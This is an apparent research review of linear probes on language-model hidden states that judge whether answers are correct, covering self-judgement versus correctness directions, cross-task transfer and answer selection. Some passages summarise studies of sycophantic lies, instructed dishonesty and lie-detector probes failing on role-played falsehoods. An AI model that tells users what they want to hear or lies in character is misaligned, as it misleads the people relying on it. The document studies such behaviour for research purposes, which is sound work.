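If a model is asked whether each of its answers is correct, and usually outputs "yes" for the correct ones and "no" for the wrong ones, the labels "correct" and "endorsed by the model" mostly agree. A probe trained to predict correctness can then learn to predict endorsement instead, and an ordinary test will barely show the difference. A selector that follows the model's judgement would favour wrong answers that the model endorses.

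### Correct answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses

Lu separated correctness from the model's own judgement using four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave eight answers at temperature 1 to every question in two sets: Math, which has problems with numerical answers, and Movies, which has questions about which actor played a given character. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu drew one of each at random and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct, yes or no. Lu kept a pair only if, for both answers, the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%. The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

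This gives four groups:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

Only groups B and C can show whether a probe follows correctness or the model's own judgement, because the two agree in groups A and D. A probe that follows correctness scores B, the correct answers the model judges wrong, above C, the wrong answers it judges correct. The order reverses if the probe follows the model's judgement.

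Writing μ for the average hidden state of a group, Lu defines three directions:

mixed = μ(A) − μ(D)

self-judgement = ½[(μ(A) − μ(B)) + (μ(C) − μ(D))]

correctness = ½[(μ(A) − μ(C)) + (μ(B) − μ(D))]

The self-judgement direction comes from comparing answers the model endorsed with answers it rejected, where both are right or both are wrong. The correctness direction comes from comparing right and wrong answers that received the same verdict from the model. The mixed direction is the sum of these two.

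In a made-up case with two dimensions, the group averages and their scores are:

| Group | Average state | Mixed (2, 8) | Self-judgement (0, 6) | Correctness (2, 2) | First number only (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, correct and endorsed | (1, 4) | 34 | 24 | 10 | 1 |
| B, correct but rejected | (1, −2) | −14 | −12 | −2 | 1 |
| C, wrong but endorsed | (−1, 2) | 14 | 12 | 2 | −1 |
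| D, wrong and rejected | (−1, −4) | −34 | −24 | −10 | −1 |

The first number separates right from wrong perfectly, but all three directions rank C above B. The correctness direction does so because correct answers also have a somewhat higher second number, and endorsement raises that number by more. The definitions imply that the correctness direction's score for B minus its score for C always equals its squared length minus its dot product with the self-judgement direction, which here is 8 − 12 = −4. So if the correctness direction has an AUROC below 0.5, it overlaps heavily with the self-judgement direction. Another linear probe might still find the correctness signal in the same hidden states.

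### What carries over between mathematics and films

Lu fitted the directions on one set of questions and used them to rank groups B and C in the other. A further direction used correctness labels alone, with the difference-of-averages method described earlier. The AUROCs are averages over the layers 40% to 80% of the way through each network:

| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Correctness labels alone, C above B | Self-judgement direction, C above B | Correctness direction, B above C |
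| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math, Movies | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies, Math | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math, Movies | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Movies, Math | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math, Movies | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Movies, Math | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math, Movies | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
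| OLMo-3-7B | Movies, Math | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The direction fitted only on correctness labels scores below chance in all eight tests, ranking wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected, although its training data contained none of the model's verdicts. The self-judgement direction works as intended in all eight.

A change of task explains only part of this. On held-out questions from the same set, the correctness direction still scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Math, where the correctness direction scored 0.693 and the self-judgement direction scored 0.652.

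Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels did not reproduce the gap between the two columns on the right. The gap also remained after correcting for answer length and output probability. In all sixteen tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which were not used for fitting, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below it.

### Two answers to the same question

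These AUROCs mostly compare answers to different questions. On Movies, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 1,853 correct answers and endorsed 293 wrong ones, which gives about 543,000 comparisons, but only 108 of them are between answers that Lu sampled for the same question. A direction that tracked how familiar a question is could therefore produce the same result, by scoring an endorsed wrong answer about a famous film above a rejected correct answer about an obscure one. Fitting the directions on differences between answers to the same question hardly changed the AUROCs, but the test still compared answers across questions.

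Across all four models and both sets, the data contain 12,438 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for selection:

| Verdict on the correct answer | Verdict on the wrong answer | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 3,533 | 28% |
| Yes | Yes | 3,085 | 25% |
| No | No | 5,429 | 44% |
| No | Yes | 391 | 3% |

The model's verdict favours the wrong answer in only 3% of pairs. In more than two thirds, both answers get the same verdict. A selector that followed the verdict when the two answers' verdicts differed and flipped a coin otherwise would pick the correct answer in 63% of these pairs.

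A correctness probe's scores on the same-verdict pairs therefore matter more for selection than its scores on the conflicts. Lu also fitted a regression to all four groups, with a separate constant for each question to remove differences between questions as well. Scores from the transferred correctness direction rose with both endorsement (average coefficient 0.46) and correctness (0.16), and each coefficient is reliably above zero in all eight tests. Averaged over the two verdicts, a correct answer thus scores somewhat higher than a wrong one with the same verdict. This advantage is smaller for endorsed answers than for rejected ones in six of the eight tests, and it almost disappears for OLMo's endorsed Math answers.

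The result is also limited by the choice of data, because requiring confident verdicts removed more than three quarters of OLMo's Math pairs and over half of Llama's. All the directions are differences of averages, which can fail where a regression would succeed, as the made-up case shows. Lu tested neither the logistic regression that most selection experiments use nor a nonlinear probe. The experiment shows that correctness labels can produce a probe that mostly follows the model's judgement, but it is unknown how much the probes in the selection experiments do so.

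### Recall and persistence as rival explanations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests that a probe may follow recall rather than judgement. The experimenters blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as resting on a learned association if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer. Such errors make up 16% of Llama-3-8B's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views. A probe's failure to detect them would therefore matter most on popular topics.

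These errors are much harder to detect than errors without such an association. A probe trained only to separate the associated errors from correct answers still reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.49 for the answer's probability. The hidden states therefore hold a little information that neither recall nor output probability explains. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to refuse instead of giving unassociated wrong answers refused 82% of the time on new cases of that kind, while the same training on associated errors produced refusals in only 33% of new cases.

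A model will probably endorse an answer it recalls, so recall and self-judgement may be largely the same signal. Neither experiment measured both. Recall is a less plausible explanation for the Math results, where the answer comes from a calculation, but the models could still endorse a solution because its steps look familiar.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examines how a probe's score changes over two turns of a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, and Tran trained a logistic regression on the hidden states to predict which of these first answers were right. The probe was then frozen, and the user asked the model to answer again, changing its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. On the 81 questions where the answer was wrong both times, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average, or by 0.32 when the question was left out of the probe's training data. The score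 also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps.

An upward shift for any repeated answer could produce the first of these results, and it would do no harm when choosing among answers from the same turn. The loss of ranking ability is more serious. After the user had pressed a plausible wrong answer on the model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while that of P(True) rose from 0.852 to 0.862. The model's own judgement, as measured by P(True), remained the better guide to correctness, so the probe can't have been merely a copy of it.

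The rise in the probe's score on persistent errors also depends on the model when the questions are held out. It was clear only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the score fell for Mistral and Phi-4. When the probe scored questions from its own training set, the rise appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

Role-play is another way to separate what a model asserts from what is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes on three models answering as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. Failures were especially common when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona prompt, which is the comparison closest to choosing among sampled answers.

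*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much more stable probe readings. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin and scored false claims that the figure would have accepted, for example that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues scored prepared statements placed in the user's turn, whereas von Klinski and colleagues scored answers that the models had generated in character. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, and sampled answers are closer to the generated answers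 that von Klinski and colleagues scored.

### What would make the score a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that correctness labels can't establish what a probe detects. Training needs statements whose truth nobody disputes, and for such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe could learn any of these and still do well on a similar test. Their probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model were right about 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 41% on negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. The model's own judgement that a statement is true can also coincide with its truth, so a probe could learn that judgement instead.

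They also argue that a score can be accurate without being the model's belief. A forecaster could make excellent predictions by reversing every stock tip from an uncle who is always wrong. All the information would come from the uncle, but the predictions would not be his beliefs, because he trades on the original tips. For a pattern in the hidden states to represent truth, it must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

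Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What it demands |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It gives consistent results for negations, combinations and paraphrases |
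| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing its output |

Under the uniformity criterion, a direction whose sign flips between subjects counts as two different readouts. Lu's self-judgement direction is therefore a better candidate for a belief than the correctness direction, because it keeps the same meaning across mathematics and films. It can also be wrong, which is a requirement for a belief. But Lu didn't test whether altering the hidden states would change the verdict, so there is no evidence that the models use either direction.

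A probe can help select correct answers without reading the model's beliefs. A probe that reported those beliefs perfectly would reproduce every misconception the model has, whereas the forecaster's method would be ideal for choosing answers. The use requirement matters for claims about what a model believes or whether it is lying, but a probe can fail it and still improve best-of-N accuracy.

### Confident errors that probes catch

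Some of the experiments in earlier sections are hard to explain if probes only copy the model's verdict. The smallest model in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues answered yes for every conclusion, yet a probe still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones, which it couldn't have done from a constant verdict. How strongly the model favoured yes could explain much of this, though, since the logit margin alone did nearly as well. On TruthfulQA, the probes of Gorbett and colleagues also ranked a model's most confident verdicts better than its confidence did.

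Tan and colleagues' probe detected errors that a model repeated in every sample, but a model may repeat an answer that it would reject if asked. The models in Lu's data rejected 47% of their own correct answers and 72% of their own wrong ones. On the question about the Welsh town, Mistral wrote "Caerleon" almost every time, but it might have said no if asked whether Caerleon was correct. In that case, a probe that followed the model's judgement could have picked "Blaenavon" too. Orgad and colleagues did not collect the model's verdicts on its answers in their selection test, so their gains on questions the model consistently got wrong could come from a probe that follows either the truth or the model's judgement.

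### Selection when the model holds a misconception

The flagging model from the section on sample size shows what a judgement-following probe does when the judgement itself is wrong. Keep the earlier numbers, with 30% of the samples correct, but suppose that the probe flags whatever the model endorses. On a misconception, the model endorses 20% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the reverse of the rates on an ordinary question. The chance of a correct choice, in percent, is:

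| N | Ordinary question | Misconception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 43 | 17 |
| 4 | 55 | 11 |
| 8 | 62 | 10 |
| Limit | 63 | 10 |

On the misconception, extra samples make the probe's accuracy worse because they increase the chance that at least one sample is a wrong answer the model endorses. If all the wrong answers are the same, majority vote does even worse, with its accuracy falling to zero. A probe that follows the model's judgement can therefore beat majority vote even on a misconception, although a random pick would beat both.

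A probe can fail in this way and still have good average accuracy. If a fraction m of the questions involve misconceptions, accuracy with many samples is (63 − 53m)%, which is above the 30% from picking at random as long as m is below 0.62. So an improvement in best-of-N accuracy over a whole test set does not show that the probe follows truth.

A direct test would collect the model's verdict on every sampled answer and report selection accuracy separately for the four combinations of verdicts. Pairwise training could also give extra weight to pairs where the model rejects the correct answer and endorses the wrong one. In the two-dimensional example, the correctness direction ranks such a pair wrongly, and training on such pairs would shift weight from the second number to the first. But Lu's data contain at most 108 of these pairs for any model and question set, and the hidden states have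 thousands of dimensions, so this training would require many more questions.

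## Using a probe on tasks it was not trained on

A probe needs labelled answers to train on, but many questions people ask a model have no answer key. One workaround is to train the probe on a task that has an answer key and use it on other tasks. Lu's self-judgement direction kept the same meaning across mathematics and films, but a probe used to select answers needs a correctness signal that also transfers between tasks.

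Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets, mainly with Mistral-7B-instruct. Five contain factual questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, a set about film roles, and HotpotQA with and without supporting documents. Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI test common sense and inference between sentences. The last two are Math and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. For each test dataset, they found the layer and token that worked best on it, trained probes on the other datasets at that same layer and token, and applied them to the test data.

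Their measure of transfer is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on the new task therefore scores 0.7, because reversing its sign would make it useful. No score on this scale can be below 0.5, so most scores being above 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer. A user without labels wouldn't know to reverse the sign and would tend to select wrong answers.

A stricter test subtracts the AUROC of the best output-probability score from the probe's AUROC. That score is the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, and it needs no training. Few transferred probes beat it. Those that do were mostly trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film roles task, or Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI. Transfer from TriviaQA to Math is an exception that the researchers could not explain, and transfer from Math to TriviaQA worked less well.

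The output score is much harder to beat on some tasks than on others. For this model it reaches 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on Math, but only 0.53 on Winobias, where a transferred probe can beat it by doing only slightly better than guessing. The transfer between factual tasks is therefore the more impressive result.

### What perpendicular directions do and don't rule out

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

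cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a trivia probe has weights (2, 0), an arithmetic probe has weights (0, 2), and both have b = 0. Their cosine is 0. The table shows the scores before conversion to probabilities:

| Answer | Hidden state | Trivia probe | Arithmetic probe | Sum of the two, (2, 2) |
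| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia, right | (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Trivia, wrong | (−1, 0.2) | −2.0 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Arithmetic, right | (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Arithmetic, wrong | (0.2, −1) | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The trivia probe gives the right trivia answer an 88% chance of being correct. The arithmetic probe gives both the right and wrong trivia answers 60%, so it could only choose between them at random. But the sum of the two probes ranks the right answer higher in both the trivia pair and the arithmetic pair. A single direction can therefore work on both tasks even when the two probes are perpendicular.

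Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared real probes this way. They used seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA for general knowledge, SQuAD for reading comprehension, BioASQ for biology, and GSM8K and SVAMP for arithmetic word problems. In the main experiment, they trained a logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the token that ends the answer. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the others, but probes transferred poorly to or from biology and mathematics.

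Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Calling the probes "orthogonal" is a slight exaggeration, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be far larger than expected by chance. Across all pairs, cosine and transfer had a correlation of 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained.

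Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones, but most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of the dimensions they used. This small overlap is limited evidence that the probes rely on different information. When several dimensions carry the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different dimensions and still rely on the same information.

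### Why more training tasks did not help

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. This shows whether a probe trained on many tasks can find what they have in common, even if each task has its own direction. On every dataset, AUROC was substantially lower than for a probe trained on the target task. The researchers also replaced the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chooses which to use for each answer, but this did no better, even when they tuned its settings on the test task.

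A further test used labels from the target task, but only to find the best weighted combination of the six other probes. This combination still performed worse than a probe trained directly on the target task, so no weighted combination of the six captures all of the signal for that task.

Training one linear probe on all seven datasets worked much better, and came close to the seven specialised probes. Adding up the weights of the specialised probes did about equally well. Azizian and colleagues read this as further evidence that the directions are perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But the result also means that one direction can work on seven tasks, as the sum does in the table. The experimenters couldn't find that direction without labels from the target task.

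Six training datasets may also be too few. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that using a wider variety of datasets clearly improved performance on new tasks, while the number of examples mattered less. The paper takes this as support for a single direction that separates a model's true outputs from its false ones.

### From shared directions to specialised ones

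Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps are right, because a model's hidden states contain some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for a few kinds and some that work for only one. They used five kinds of true and false statements. Gemini 3 Pro generated four kinds: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). The ethical statements came from an existing dataset. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

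The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and was labeled a lie. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. This is partly because training on those labels pushes a probe to give true statements low scores.

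A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. To find directions that work on only one set, Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on one set at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own set but close to chance on the others.

They also propose a better way to predict transfer. Ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, although hidden states hardly vary along most of them. Their version weights the dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data:

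cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

In the table above, the trivia probe and the sum have an ordinary cosine of 0.71. But the trivia states vary only in the first dimension, where the two probes have the same weight, so the new measure is 1. Over all pairs of datasets, the new measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine.

That 98% is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also rank the answers well. The measure requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can explain a failed transfer afterwards, but a user who has no labels can't use it to predict one.

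Training after the initial text-prediction stage also affects how well a probe transfers. A probe trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 on the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 on the chat version. A selector trained on such statements may therefore fail to detect when a chat model's answer repeats a user's mistaken claim.

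The shared direction doesn't seem to drive what the model writes. When Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along it, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on SimpleQA fell slightly, whereas most of the specialised directions raised it slightly. So the shared direction is a poor candidate for a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, although it could still help rank answers.

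Ying and colleagues disagree with Azizian and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. A shared direction can exist even if a probe trained on other tasks doesn't find it, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception. Neither group used a probe to choose among sampled answers to one question.

### Choosing among solutions to new mathematics problems

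Li and Zhu trained HSRM, their small network that takes hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps as input, on either GSM8K or MATH-500. They then used it to choose among eight solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, with no training on that benchmark. HSRM beat EORM, the 55-million-parameter text verifier, with all four sizes of Qwen3 generator and both training sets. Its results were also close to those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the large process reward model.

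Grade-school word problems and olympiad problems differ greatly in difficulty, so this is a real change of data. But both are mathematics written out in steps by the same generator, much as TriviaQA and Natural Questions are both factual recall. The transfer test also omits simple scores such as total log-probability, and comparison with such scores made Orgad and colleagues' matrix less impressive. Even when Li and Zhu trained HSRM on OlympiadBench itself, it beat the best simple score by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so it may have no advantage over them in the transfer test. All the methods also remained far below the oracle.

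### Transfer between programming languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) used the same programming problems in Python, C++ and Java, so that only the language differed between training and testing. Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote ten programs per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests. Each model then read its own programs and answered Yes or No to whether each one was correct.

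The researchers compared six predictors, including output confidence, a linear probe and LAT. Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". The linear probe reads the hidden state from which the model gives its verdict. For each of many problems, LAT takes the difference between the hidden states for a passing and a failing program, then finds the main direction of these differences.

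Two of the predictors are causal. They use a six-dimensional part of the hidden state, chosen so that copying it from one program's run into another's also transfers the verdict. The value probe is a logistic regression on those six numbers. Counterfactual simulation copies them into 16 other runs and averages the resulting probabilities of "Yes". The sixth predictor, EigenScore, measures how much the hidden states differ across several programs for one problem. It gives one score for the whole problem, so it can't be used to choose between programs.

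The table gives the pooled AUROC of the other five for predicting whether a program is correct:

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | GPT-OSS, same language | GPT-OSS, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
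| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

On a language it was not trained on, the linear probe loses most of its lead over output confidence with Qwen3-Coder and all of it with GPT-OSS. LAT and the causal methods keep a significant lead of 0.04 to 0.05 with Qwen3-Coder, but no trained method has a significant lead with GPT-OSS.

Performance can drop more when the benchmark changes. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. On Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs, a linear probe trained on the same benchmark reaches 0.844, but one trained on BigCodeBench reaches 0.697, well below output confidence at 0.815. On BigCodeBench programs, training on LiveCodeBench instead of BigCodeBench lowers the result only from 0.688 to 0.656, mainly because BigCodeBench is hard for every method. An earlier thesis, *Introspective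 Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), also found that probes could transfer between code tasks but that the loss depended on the setting.

The causal methods were more useful for predicting whether the model's own Yes or No verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the value probe scored 0.728 on that task and the linear probe scored 0.668. For GPT-OSS, neither causal method was clearly better than the linear probe. No method reliably predicted whether the verdict was right on a new benchmark.

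For selection, the AUROC within a problem matters more. Campos and colleagues report it for linear probes that read the states from when the model wrote the program, without a separate request for a verdict:

| Generator | Token | All programs, same language | All programs, new language | Within problem, same language | Within problem, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder | Last of the program | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
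| Qwen3-Coder | Last of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.514 | 0.531 |
| GPT-OSS | Last of the program | 0.864 | 0.673 | 0.781 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS | Last of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.478 |

For Qwen3-Coder, testing the probe on a new programming language lowers the pooled AUROC by 0.10 and leaves the within-problem AUROC unchanged. The probe gets worse at recognising hard problems, but this doesn't affect selection, which compares answers to the same problem. The result is different for GPT-OSS, where the probe could tell right programs from wrong ones fairly well in a familiar language but lost over half of that ability in a new one.

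Both probes score about 0.62 when comparing programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, output confidence does equally well in a new language (0.629) and needs no labels, but it requires an extra prompt for every program. Campos and colleagues recommend using these predictors to decide which problems need checking, not to choose among programs.

The experiments by Orgad and colleagues and by Azizian and colleagues used one answer per question, so their matrices can't distinguish between these two abilities. A probe that transfers well on pooled answers may still select poorly. In the 32-sample experiment, the TriviaQA probe separated right from wrong answers to Natural Questions well overall but poorly among answers to the same question.

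### Direction, threshold and answer format

A probe can do badly on a new task because its threshold or direction is wrong, or because the answers look different and it reads the wrong token. These problems affect selection differently.

Suppose the new task shifts every hidden state by the same vector c. Every score then changes by w·c. In the multiplication example from the first section, the four answers had scores of −0.4, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 before conversion to probabilities. If w·c is 3, the probe would assign all four at least an 88% chance of being correct, so a detector with a threshold of 50% would accept all three wrong answers. Best-of-4 selection would still return 408, because the order is the same. A rule that stops sampling at the first answer above the threshold would return the first sample, 398, which is wrong.

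Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on template sentences and applied it to 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written. Its AUROC was 0.76, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classified only 62% of the statements correctly. Raising the threshold to about 0.87 increased its accuracy to 71%. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* repeated the test with similar results.

Setting a safe threshold for accepting answers on an unseen task is difficult. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With the default threshold, their probes accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method the researchers tried lowered the average to 9%, but it also rejected about three quarters of the right answers. Choosing among answers to the same question needs no threshold, so it avoids this problem as long as the new task shifts the scores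 of all the answers about equally.

If the direction a probe learned on its training task is perpendicular to anything that varies with correctness on the new task, selection is no better than random, and if the direction is reversed, selection is worse than random.

The effect of a change in answer format can be mistaken for a problem with the probe's direction. If a probe was trained at the last token of a short answer, it isn't obvious which token to read in a 40-line program or a proof. Orgad and colleagues found that reading the end of the response instead of the answer itself lowered AUROC by up to 14 points on TriviaQA, even though the task was the same. Armstrong and colleagues' direction for short multiple-choice options failed to improve on greedy TriviaQA answers, but both the format and the task had changed, so either could be responsible.

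*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* also shows that a probe can lose accuracy without any change of task. On Llama 2-7B, the probe correctly classified 83% of template sentences about topics it hadn't seen. Many of the false sentences were easy to spot, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". When the researchers chose false versions to which the model assigned high probability, accuracy fell but was still 74% to 77%.

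They then had the model answer TriviaQA questions in full sentences and kept only the questions it answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. For one such question, the model gave both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Even after training on sentences like these from other quiz sites, the classifier was right only 56% to 59% of the time, depending on the layer, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

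This test is close to selection because each question contributes both right and wrong answers, so recognising hard questions barely helps. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about high scores on prepared statements, including those of Ying and colleagues. But it may understate how well probes work in general, because this classifier used the last token of the sentence. Orgad and colleagues' probe used the answer itself, and with a newer model it picked the right answer for 78% of TriviaQA questions with two competing answers.

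### How many new labels a probe needs

The number of labels needed depends on what went wrong. A reversed sign takes the fewest labels to find. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.28 within questions on the new task, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one 28% of the time. With one pair from each of eleven questions, there is about a 94% chance that the probe ranks the wrong answer higher in most pairs, which would indicate the reversal. Correcting the threshold takes more labels because it requires estimating the share of wrong answers the probe accepts. If the true share is around 30%, estimating it to within ten points takes roughly 80 wrong answers.

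A new direction requires retraining, and the best guide to how much work that takes is the amount of data a new probe needs. Li and Zhu's results with HSRM suggest that 25 problems may be enough to train a weak selector on GSM8K and that a better one takes hundreds. On the harder MATH-500, even 125 problems gave a weak selector. Each problem needs only one known answer to label all 64 sampled solutions.

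Starting from the old probe could reduce these numbers, but Campos and colleagues leave open whether a few labels from the new setting are enough. Azizian and colleagues tried and failed to combine six old probes, which suggests that reweighting existing directions won't always work.

Checking whether the old probe still works also requires labels. With one right and one wrong answer per question, an AUROC of 0.6 is two standard errors above chance only with about 100 questions. That is four times as many as in HSRM's smallest GSM8K training set, although several samples per question would reduce the number of questions needed.
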